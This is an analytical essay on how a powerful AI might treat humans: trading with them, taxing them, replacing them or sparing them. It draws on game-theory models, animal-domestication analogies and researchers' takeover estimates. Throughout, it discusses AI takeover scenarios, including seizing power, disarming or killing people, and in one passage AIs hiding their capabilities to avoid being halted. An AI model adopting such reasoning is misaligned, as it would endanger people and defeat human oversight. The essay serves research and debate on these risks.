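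The last column below shows how many Nvidia H100s, AI chips from 2022, the land could power all year. This assumes 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

| Diet | Land per person | Solar power from that land | Average power | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in 2010 | 0.59 hectares | 590 MWh a year | 67 kW | About 50 |
| Vegan | 0.14 hectares | 140 MWh a year | 16 kW | About 12 |

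The food a person eats in a year contains about 1 megawatt-hour of energy, so the solar panels yield 140 to 590 times as much. Plants turn less than 1 percent of sunlight into living matter, while panels turn 15 to 20 percent into electricity. More energy is lost when people feed crops to animals.

An H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Twelve would do about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ and fifty about 5 × 10¹⁶, both near the low end of the range Restrepo gives for a brain. Even with these chips, the land that feeds one person might support about one brain's worth of computing. The chips run all day, while a full-time worker works only about a fifth of the hours in a year. Newer chips do several times more computing with the same power, while brains aren't getting more efficient.

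Land doesn't yet limit AI, though. Twelve H100s would cost around $300,000, not counting solar panels and batteries. That much money would feed a person for decades. Panels also don't need good soil, so an AI could cover the deserts before it needed any farmland.

Data centres currently use very little land. The blogger Andy Masley estimates that they would need perhaps 2,500 to 5,000 more square miles if they all ran on solar power. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado (about 104,000 square miles) between 2000 and 2024, and still grew more food than ever on what was left. Any competition for farmland is well in the future, and whether it happens depends on how far AI keeps growing.

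A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* describes what would happen if AI could replace people completely and used fewer physical resources. People would have a comparative advantage only in theory, and the resources that keep them alive would produce more if used for AI labour. A herder makes the same comparison when gazelles eat grass that could feed goats.

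### Ants and bees

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that an AI would trade with people. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this reply misunderstands ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), she lists work that ants could do for us, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and carrying glue into cracks.

Grace also estimates what this would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost perhaps $3 as sugar, and they might need $5 worth to make the work worthwhile. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She estimates that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could keep its floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

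On her account, we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, and ants may not be able to remember a deal. If we could give them even a very simple message, such as that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey outside, both sides would gain. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to trade between them.

Grace's own list includes pest control, which people have used ants for since about AD 400. In southern China, growers put nests of weaver ants in their citrus trees and laid bamboo strips between the branches so that the ants could cross. The growers didn't need to negotiate, because the ants already wanted to eat the pests. This complicates Grace's explanation, because being unable to talk rules out most of the work that ants could do, but not all of it.

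The larger weakness is that ants can do things people can't, and Grace accepts that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. She expects that we might keep various niche uses for a while, and that even an unskilled creature can move out of the way. But moving is worth no more to the AI than the cost of removing people by force. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the idea of trading with ants. If so, his result partly answers Grace's question. An AI would have a reason to trade with people, but what it paid them wouldn't grow with its wealth.

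Bees offer a more hopeful comparison. People could do bees great harm, but they protect many of them because bees pollinate crops. The bees don't know they are useful and never had to bargain for protection. An AI might likewise discover that people provide something it would rather not lose.

Farmers protect bees because the alternatives are worse. In the pear orchards of Hanyuan, in south-western China, workers brush pollen onto the blossom by hand, partly because pesticides killed the local insects, and this takes a great deal of labour. But substitutes can improve. California's almond growers rent huge numbers of hives every spring, and some have now planted Independence, a variety bred to need far fewer bees. People are also much more careful with honey bees than with the thousands of wild bee species whose value to farmers is small or unknown.

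Soares and Yudkowsky think that an AI would go further and rebuild the matter in people into something more useful. If it could turn the atoms in a human body into a better worker or trading partner, it would gain more by doing that than by trading with the person. They compare people to cows, which we haven't replaced because we can't yet make anything better for the job from the same materials, though researchers are trying to grow meat without the animal. In their supplement, they claim more generally that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

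I find the claim persuasive for an AI that can make nearly anything with few resources and cares only about results. I find it less persuasive for the period before an AI can do that, when substitutes take time to build and people already exist. A worker already grown and trained may be worth keeping even if nobody would create one from scratch, just as farmers kept using old horses for years after breeding new ones had stopped being profitable. The claim also doesn't apply to goals that are directly about people, such as wanting people to exist, because no substitute would satisfy them.

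### People and the six obstacles

If an AI did want to breed people for use, Diamond's six obstacles to domestication would give a rough idea of how suitable people would be. The ratings below are only an exercise and don't come from any published study.

| Obstacle | How people compare | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | Eat almost any kind of food, mostly plants if necessary | Suitable |
| Growth rate | Take about 18 years to grow up, usually one child at a time | Very poor |
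| Breeding in captivity | Have had children even in slavery | Mixed |
| Disposition | Make weapons, plan escapes and organise revolts | Poor |
| Panic | Can understand an explanation and seldom bolt | Suitable |
| Herd structure | Live in groups, follow leaders and tolerate strangers in cities | Suitable |

Whether enslaved people had enough children to maintain their numbers depended on their conditions. The enslaved population of the United States grew through births after Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, but on many Caribbean sugar plantations deaths outnumbered births. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, where people can choose how many children to have. So an AI could not count on people to maintain their numbers, even if it treated them well.

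An animal's disposition matters less the stronger its keeper is. People are more dangerous to other people than African buffalo are, but an advanced AI might find them no harder to manage than a zoo finds a rhinoceros. Language would also make people easier to manage. A farmer can't tell a gazelle that the fence is there to keep lions out, but an AI could explain its terms to people, and they might agree to them.

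People's slow growth is the obstacle to domestication that an AI would have the least reason to accept. Someone has to feed, house and teach a child for about 18 years, longer than it takes to raise an elephant, while copying a trained AI onto another computer takes minutes. Selective breeding would be slower still. Belyaev's foxes were noticeably tamer after ten generations, which would take about 250 years in people. An AI that wanted more obedient workers could train a new AI system long before then.

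## Bargaining models of people and an AI that needs little from them

Horses had no say in what farmers did with them, but people can refuse to work, move away, fight back or offer a deal. An AI that wanted something from people would therefore have to consider how they would respond. Game theory works out what each side would do in such situations if it expected the other to act in its own interest.

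Two recent models reach nearly opposite conclusions. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI with no concern for people would seldom have reason to ruin them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that once an AI needs little from people, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as they were before AI.

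### Why an uncaring AI might not take everything

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper. He then removes people's defences from the scenario one at a time.

At first, people can punish theft, for example with fines or by limiting the AI's electricity, but they will do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If the AI steals zinc, people lose 50. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost 20, the threat is believable, so the AI buys the zinc. If it would cost 80, the AI steals because it expects people to put up with the theft.

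In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other regions. People can move their zinc production to a region where the AI takes less, and they leave for good if the local AI ever takes everything. The local AI can therefore take everything once or "skim", taking a smaller amount each year and leaving people enough to make them stay.

In the third version, people have nowhere to go, because there is only one dominant AI or the AIs collude. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down to rule a territory takes less from it than a passing raider, because he wants to take from it again next year. People who lose everything have little reason to mine much zinc afterwards, so the AI may do better to tax them.

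The same condition decides both the second and third versions. Let G be what the AI gets in the year it grabs everything, L what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year from skimming or taxing. Let δ be its patience, the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. The AI holds back if:

δ(G − L) ≥ G − T

If grabbing everything brings in 100 in the first year and 10 a year after that, while taxing brings in 40 every year, the AI taxes as long as its discount factor δ is at least two-thirds.

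Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what it could do with the zinc now. If it could increase its resources by more than 50 percent a year by investing them, zinc next year would be worth less than two-thirds as much to it as zinc today, and in this example it would grab everything despite its long life.

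In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no reason to leave anything behind. But people move first, and they can choose to mine only enough for themselves, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. It can then leave them alone or pay in advance for zinc that they haven't mined yet. If the trade is worth 40 to the AI and it could get 30 by looking elsewhere, it pays in advance as long as it values zinc it receives later at three-quarters or more of its value today. Thompson adapts this version from a study of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

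He calls this the bleakest case, but under the payoffs he assigns, people paid in advance do better than people who pay the tax. Those paid in advance do well only because the AI can't force them to work, and a much stronger AI probably could.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about their future output. Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, because such an AI would have less reason to seek power. Thompson thinks this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would have no reason to hold back.

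He accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. This is roughly how a farmer treats a dairy herd. The history of slavery suggests that this protection is weak when replacements are cheap. Caribbean sugar planters had a long-term interest in their plantations but not in any particular worker, and they made up for the high death rate among enslaved people by buying more people from Africa.

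### Where the model needs people to produce something

All four versions assume that people make something the AI wants. Thompson defends this in a footnote by appeal to comparative advantage, arguing that the AI could mine zinc better than people but that its computing is worth more on harder problems. People therefore do the mining, which gives the AI a tax base to protect.

He also doesn't let the AI remove people and work the mines with robots, as a real AI might. The AI in his model can trade with people, steal or skim from them, tax them or ignore them. Stealing reduces later output in the model because nobody replaces the people who stop mining.

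Thompson briefly considers an AI that supplies itself and has no use for anything people own. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to pollute less, and that they would try harder to do so if the harm were greater. But a bribe has to be something the AI wants, and he has assumed that this AI needs nothing from people, so they might have nothing to offer it, however much they wanted to reduce the harm.

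### Contract and property rights for AIs

The law could also affect whether people and an AI trade or fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. They propose this to keep people safe rather than for the AI's welfare.

Under current law an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these invented payoffs.

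| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

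A treaty not to attack wouldn't help either, since no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side could sue if the other didn't deliver. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack, and there are more trades to come.

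The paper says that impatience would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this isn't right if the number needed is already large. In its example, if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than a successful attack is worth. The loss in value from one trade to the next has to be under 0.06 percent for trading to be worth more. That is much easier to achieve if the parties trade every hour than if they trade once a year. The result depends on how much the trade is worth compared with everything an attacker could seize.

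Even when trade is worth more, the best reply to an expected attack is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help by signaling that people intend to cooperate. They would withhold some others, including rights to self-improvement, privacy and unlimited copying, because these could quickly change the balance of power.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which could do great damage but would risk a great deal in a fight. They accept that people could sell their land and other resources only until the AI had bought them all. After that, people's safety depends on their labour staying valuable to the AI. Like Noah Smith, they think labour could stay valuable if the AI is short of chips but not if it is short of energy, in which case they expect the AI to seize the world's power supply. Contracts can therefore help people and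 an AI only while both have something to gain from trade.

### Comparing the bargain with life before AI

A peaceful deal can still leave people worse off than they used to be, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If a powerful newcomer settles upstream of a farm and could divert the river, the farmer might willingly pay for water and still wish the newcomer had never arrived. Mohseni therefore compares the deal between people and an AI with life before AI. He calls the relationship mutualism only if both sides do better than they would without each other.

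In his model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- The AI's *independence* is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep if it stopped supporting people. An independence of 0 means that it can produce nothing without them, and 1 means that it doesn't need them at all.
- The *sustaining share* is the smallest share of the resources that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working.
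- The *restoring share* is the share at which people are as well off as they were before AI. It is less than the whole because AI makes resources more productive in human hands.

Suppose the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources if people were working for it. If it keeps everything and stops supporting people, its output is multiplied by its independence, so with an independence of 0.8 it produces 80. If it leaves people 15 percent of the resources, and that is enough to keep them working, it produces 85. The most it would give up to keep them working is 20 percent of the resources, or one minus its independence.

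An AI that doesn't care about people can therefore make a deal that benefits both sides only if:

independence < 1 − (the larger of the sustaining share and the restoring share)

If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of them to live as they did before, so the restoring share is 0.1. With a sustaining share of 0.05, the AI's independence has to stay below 0.9. At an independence of 0.95, the AI would leave people less than 5 percent of the resources, worth less than half of what they used to have.

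| How many times as productive resources become | Restoring share | Independence must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The last row uses the same sustaining share of 0.05, which is now the larger of the two and sets the limit. Better technology can therefore reduce what it takes to satisfy people, but this doesn't help once the AI can do without their work.

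The AI's raw capability doesn't appear in the condition. An AI a thousand times more capable produces a thousand times more both with people's help and without it, so the share it would give up stays the same. Mohseni separately assumes that more capable AIs will also be more independent, but he doesn't derive this from the model.

The condition also limits what comparative advantage can do for people. Comparative advantage implies that people add something to what the AI produces, so independence is below 1. But they need to add more than the AI gives up by granting them their restoring share. Competition among AIs has the same limit. Rival AIs that bid for people's help will raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from the deal, and at an independence of 0.95 that happens when people get 5 percent. Thompson's rival AIs therefore protect people only while people's help is worth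 bidding for.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people the sustaining share or just enough to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Farmers feed working oxen on much the same terms. Suppose people would lose half their former welfare if talks failed, resources are ten times as productive, and the sustaining share is 0.05. People would then end up with about 62 percent of their former welfare, even though the AI needs their work.

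Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but without the AI caring about people, the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities, but they show that bargaining power can matter as much as whether a deal is possible.

### Threats

People might also be able to damage the AI if talks failed, which would raise the most it would give them by the share of its full output that they could destroy. If the AI is completely independent, people can keep their former standard of living only if that share is larger than the restoring share, which is a tenth in the example.

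As the AI becomes more productive, the same attack destroys a smaller share of its output. An attack that could destroy 20 percent of it today would destroy 2 percent once the AI produced ten times as much. People would then have to find ways to do ten times the damage to keep their bargaining position.

Salib and Goldstein mention one such threat, a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI values if the AI seized power, modeled on the Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons after the country's leaders were dead. But an AI that tolerates people only because of what they could destroy would be better off without them. It has a reason to try to disarm them, whereas an AI that needs their work has a reason to keep them healthy.

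### How much the AI would have to care

Mohseni finds that once people have neither kind of leverage, the relationship stays good only if the AI cares about them. He measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining weight going to its own goal.

In the example, a fully independent AI gives up a tenth of its output if it leaves people their restoring share. The more the AI can produce, the more it gives up, so it has to care more about people to leave them that share. The table below gives the minimum alignment needed under any method of dividing the gains, and the higher figure needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power.

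| AI's output from all the resources | Minimum alignment | With nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

These numbers depend on the units for output and welfare, so 0.94 has no meaning by itself. The upward trend doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI, relative to their value to people, as its capability grows. An AI with a goal it could finish would need less alignment. So would one whose technology made resources more productive for people as fast as for itself. The figure in the right-hand column would then stay at 0.73.

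### Trouble along the way

People currently have a great deal of leverage over AI, so they could try to settle the terms now. But an AI that is becoming stronger can't easily guarantee that it will keep to them later. Mohseni shows that people might halt AI development to protect what they have, even when continuing would have made both sides better off, because they can't trust the AI to keep its promise. If people plan to halt any AI that becomes too capable, capable AIs have a reason to hide their abilities, even if they mean well.

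People would also have to deal with more than one AI. Suppose that aligned AIs leave people a tenth of the resources and misaligned AIs leave them nothing, so the misaligned AIs can grow faster. To prevent this, penalties have to take at least a tenth of a misaligned AI's resources on average. If inspectors catch 40 percent of misaligned AIs and take half their resources, the average penalty is 20 percent and the misaligned AIs die out. If inspectors catch only 15 percent, the average penalty is 7.5 percent and the misaligned AIs spread.

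If the inspectors are AIs from the same population, the penalty weakens as the share of misaligned AIs grows. With the initial detection rate of 40 percent, the tipping point comes when half the AIs are misaligned.

It may also be that only a few people have leverage. If an AI can get the help it needs from any of several similar groups, they undercut one another until none does better than it would with no deal. A group that controls something scarce, such as the supply of chips, can hold out for more. In one of Mohseni's examples, such a group makes up 5 percent of the population and stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The other 95 percent need a high degree of alignment to do so even when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the 95 percent bargain less effectively and lose more in a conflict,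 but both assumptions are plausible for people the AI can easily replace.

### Mohseni's replies to objections

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which produce energy inside animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived for more than a billion years. Mohseni argues that they last because the cell still needs them. One microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do a vital job they had done. He also cites American horses and mules, which declined when people stopped needing them. Domestic animals that remain useful do survive, but their keepers control their breeding, and he doesn't think people who hope for a partnership with AI have that in mind.

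Another objection is that an enormously rich AI economy could easily spare what people need. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people's needs easier to meet, but an AI that doesn't care about people still loses a little by meeting them, and it would need some reason to accept even a small loss.

He concedes more to the objection that an independent AI could leave people alone. If it can get what it wants without taking anything from them, people keep their former standard of living when bargaining fails. The partnership still ends, but people are worse off only if the AI also wants the land, energy or materials they use. It could get these by outbidding people, without attacking them.

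Laws might also protect people after they lose their leverage, but Mohseni asks who would enforce them. If another AI does, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the laws are built into the AI, it is already aligned in the relevant sense. If some people control AI as a tool, everyone else depends on how those people treat them.

### Institutions that needed people

People may lose influence even if no AI breaks a law or disobeys its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. But an institution that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers also has to keep them alive and reasonably willing, whether or not anyone votes.

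In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because those people earn money by working. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies might increasingly produce for AI systems and their owners.

A government similarly depends on its citizens. It taxes their earnings and recruits them as police, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A government with automated police and tax revenue from AI companies would have less to fear from protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income and tends to be less accountable because it needs little from its citizens.

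Oil states are mixed evidence for this. Qatar has little democracy and hardly taxes its citizens, but it gives them free healthcare and education and employs many of them in well-paid government jobs. It can easily afford this because it has few citizens and a large oil income. Foreigners do most of the work and have far fewer rights. Qatar needs them as a group, but it can replace any one of them, so they have little bargaining power.

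Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't easily use one institution to correct another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Competition also pushes institutions to rely less on people, since a company or an army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

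They distinguish an outcome in which people live comfortably while AI systems make nearly all the important decisions from one in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The argument explains why institutions could stop needing people better than it explains why people would then lose access to necessities. A government that didn't need its citizens might neglect them, but it would have a reason to take what they consume only if it had another use for it.

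### Whether the AI could do without people

Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly because Thompson assumes that people will go on producing something the AI can't get with fewer resources by itself, while Mohseni assumes that this will stop being true. Adding replacement to the earlier zinc example shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose the AI could spend 200 on robots. Starting the next year, they would produce 90 a year on the land and in the mines that people now use. The table gives the total value of each choice to the AI, with later years discounted.

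| Patience (δ) | Tax people | Take everything once | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −110 |
| 0.7 | 133 | 123 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 610 |

An impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them with robots, because the investment in robots takes time to recover. The patience that protects people in Thompson's model can therefore harm them once the AI has a substitute. If the robots produced only 40 a year, the AI would never choose them, and Thompson's conclusion would still hold.

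American farmers had the kind of long-term interest in their horses that Thompson relies on, since mistreating a horse would have lost them years of its work. But their long-term interest in the farm's output also gave them a reason to replace the horses with tractors.

Whether an AI reaches that point depends on its independence from people, which tests of its abilities don't measure. An AI might be able to solve any engineering problem and still need people to mine copper. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI depends on people for its labour, chips and power. People still run most of the supply chain for chips and power, so AI's independence is presumably low today.

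## Reasons other than use for an AI to keep people

An AI that no longer needed people might keep them because it cared about them, or leave them alone because it had no reason to do anything else. Animals have survived both ways. People feed retired horses and breed European bison because they care about them, while most wild birds live near people who give them no thought.

### The horse argument

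Soares and Yudkowsky think a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would keep people only if it cared about them. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a few of the remaining horses stayed useful, but most are there because people like them. People would likewise have to stay useful to the AI or have it care about them in particular. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the AI to find better uses for people's matter and energy, and they think it is unlikely to care about people even slightly if companies race to build it.

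They add that even the horse's fate, if it befell people, would be the worst event in human history. The number of horses fell by more than 80 percent, and the same fall among people would leave about 1.6 billion alive. They describe the horse's decline as a massive rise in deaths, but American owners reduced numbers mostly by breeding fewer foals, so a closer human parallel would be a long fall in births.

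Soares doubts that a very capable AI would care about people. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a brilliant AI could want almost anything. Human values are also complicated, and an AI that got them slightly wrong might leave out something essential. He therefore thinks that making a very capable AI care a little about people is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of alignment. Training also rewards behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI that helps people because it wants high ratings acts much like one that cares about them, until it can get what it wants without them.

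### How little care might be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. But because sparing people would use so little of an AI's resources, he thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too sure that it wouldn't care about people at all.

He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could ever have. Most of the gain would be time, since keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, or 60 billion months, so an AI that started collecting its light a month late would lose about one part in 60 billion of that light.

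Burning the Earth's plants and animals for energy wouldn't add much either. Soares estimates from memory that everything living on a square metre contains about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there, but he argues that an indifferent AI would take that energy as well as the sunlight.

A trillionth of the world's output is about 100 dollars a year. People spend much larger shares of their income on things that matter little to them. Looking after Europe's bison probably takes less than a millionth of Europe's output, but still hundreds of times more than a billionth.

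Christiano gives several reasons to expect at least this much kindness from an AI. People are the only highly intelligent species we know, and they care a little about weaker creatures, though evolution did not specifically select for this. An AI with many different motives is more likely to have a kind one. AIs also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. Training is unlikely to remove kindness that takes so few resources.

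People are only one species, which is a small sample. Other animals are some evidence against Christiano's view, since hardly any look after a weaker species without getting food from it or being deceived. But no other animal understands what a different species wants as well as people do, so people may still be the best guide to a mind that would understand us.

### Shares and totals

An AI that cares slightly about people will spare them only if it weighs that care in a certain way. One reader gave an example in a comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In it, an AI loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. The solar system has only one star, so the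 AI would seem to have good reason to spare them.

But if the AI could reach billions of galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be several galaxies, each with billions of stars. Even a trillionth would be more than eight million stars. If a month's delay meant losing that much, an AI that simply chose the option with the highest total score would kill everyone to avoid the delay, even though it cared about people.

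Christiano avoids this result by measuring an AI's kindness as the share of its resources it would spend on weaker creatures. An AI that would spend a billionth on them would do so however much it owned, roughly as a person might give a fixed share of their income to charity. The AI in Mohseni's bargaining model has insatiable goals, so the alignment it needs rises with its output. It is an open question which kind of mind an advanced AI would have. People seem closer to Christiano's kind, since even someone who tries to maximise total happiness would probably refuse to kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy.

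### Caring about people or about something like them

Soares also doubts that people are kind in the way the argument requires. He might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight interest in people might use a billionth of its resources for improved people, or for something that merely resembles them. An AI that gave everyone exactly what they asked for might also ruin all but the most careful people, and it would have to decide whether a baby's wishes include growing up.

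People would be safe only with an AI that wanted actual people and would accept no substitute. Christiano says he means this kind of care. He thinks people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, and don't just enjoy having cows around. The evidence from pets is mixed, since owners are attached to their own dogs but breeders have also reshaped pugs to suit human taste.

### Deaths that slight care would not prevent

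In his essay, Greenblatt considers how many people would die if misaligned AIs took nearly all power. He distinguishes three causes of death and guesses how likely each is to cause extinction.

| Cause of death | Would slight care prevent it? | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industry makes the Earth unliveable | Usually | 15% |
| AIs kill people to gain or keep power | Rarely | 5% |
| AIs want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | Rarely | 4% |

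He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. But he expects slight motivation to fail to keep people alive in about one case in five. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, or rivals might be racing and unable to agree to slow down. They might also never act on the motivation, as governments and companies seldom act on their smallest priorities. AIs that cared slightly might also save people's lives and nothing more, for example by keeping them in a shelter while the oceans boiled. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die after a takeover and puts extinction at about 25 percent.

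These are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the essay as low-effort notes. The reader who gave the example about stars puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, partly because AIs that had gained real concern for people from training probably wouldn't have taken over. That is a good reason to expect less kindness from an AI that has seized power than from AIs in general. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back, so few would die merely as bystanders to industrial growth. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

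### Maternal care

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to make AI care about people much more than slightly. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people can't keep smarter machines permanently subservient (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He proposes instead giving AI a "maternal instinct" so that it protects people as a mother protects her baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

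Hinton expects a superintelligent AI to want to survive and to gain more control. According to Fortune, the only example he can give of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother with her baby. He thinks no other relationship between people and such an AI would end well. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, as quoted in Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI*.

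People would need an AI to care for them as most mothers care for their child, whom they would refuse to exchange for a cleverer or better-behaved one. But the baby does nothing to create this attachment. Mothers care for their babies because ancestors who did so left more descendants, and an AI has no such history with people. Hinton therefore describes a goal more than a way to reach it. An AI's maternal care might also attach to something other than people, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest.

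### An AI with no reason to harm people

People might not need the AI's care if it had no motive to hurt them. Thompson grants that an AI that could supply itself would have little reason to steal. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) similarly argues that no sane being kills others unless they are a real threat, and that an AI wouldn't enslave people because robots are cheaper and more reliable. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* adds that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often avoided catastrophe. It argues that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with, avoid or ignore people.

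Barnett puts more weight on the incentives that people create. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* he argues that AIs with legal freedom could pursue their goals peacefully, while AIs that people treat as tools would have a reason to rebel. People would lose influence but might still prosper, as many European aristocrats did when industry made their class less important. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he suggested that people could live off savings and property, as retirees do. He added that the law already protects each of us, though we are much weaker than the rest of society combined.

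In the same discussion, Ian Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat. He also asked what would happen if AIs invested better than people. If each side started with half of all wealth, and people's investments grew by 5 percent a year while the AIs' grew by 10 percent, then after 50 years people would be 11 times as rich but own only about 9 percent of the total. That would be a good outcome if people mainly bought things that AI had made cheap, but a poor one if they had to bid against AIs for land.

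An AI that didn't need people would have one less motive to rob or enslave them, but it would still have a motive to use the places where they live. Farmers who ploughed up grassland didn't need its wild animals and seldom wished them harm, but the animals lost their habitat anyway. *Moral Attitudes* points out that even selfish people set aside land for conservation, but they do so because some of them value wildlife, so this is an example of care. Soares describes an extreme version of the danger, in which an AI builds so many solar collectors around the Sun that the Earth freezes.

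He also thinks even an indifferent AI would see people as a threat, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Others reply that AI guards could watch everyone closely using little energy compared with what human bodies use. A very powerful AI could probably do this, but a weaker one still fighting for control might find it safer to kill people.

### People as pets

Dogs have benefited from people's affection more than almost any other animal. In Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI*, the economist Tyler Cowen observes that dogs get food, toys and surgery from a much cleverer species because owners bred the friendly ones and often put down the nasty ones. He expected chatbots to win people over in the same way, since people would recommend the bots they liked best. If an advanced AI were in charge, people would have to win its affection instead.

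Dogs became appealing to people over thousands of years, but an AI might go from needing people to not needing them within a single human generation, which would leave people less time to become appealing to it. Dogs also never had to compete with an animal designed to be better company. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that horses would have declined further if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. An AI able to design its own companions could choose them over people from the beginning.

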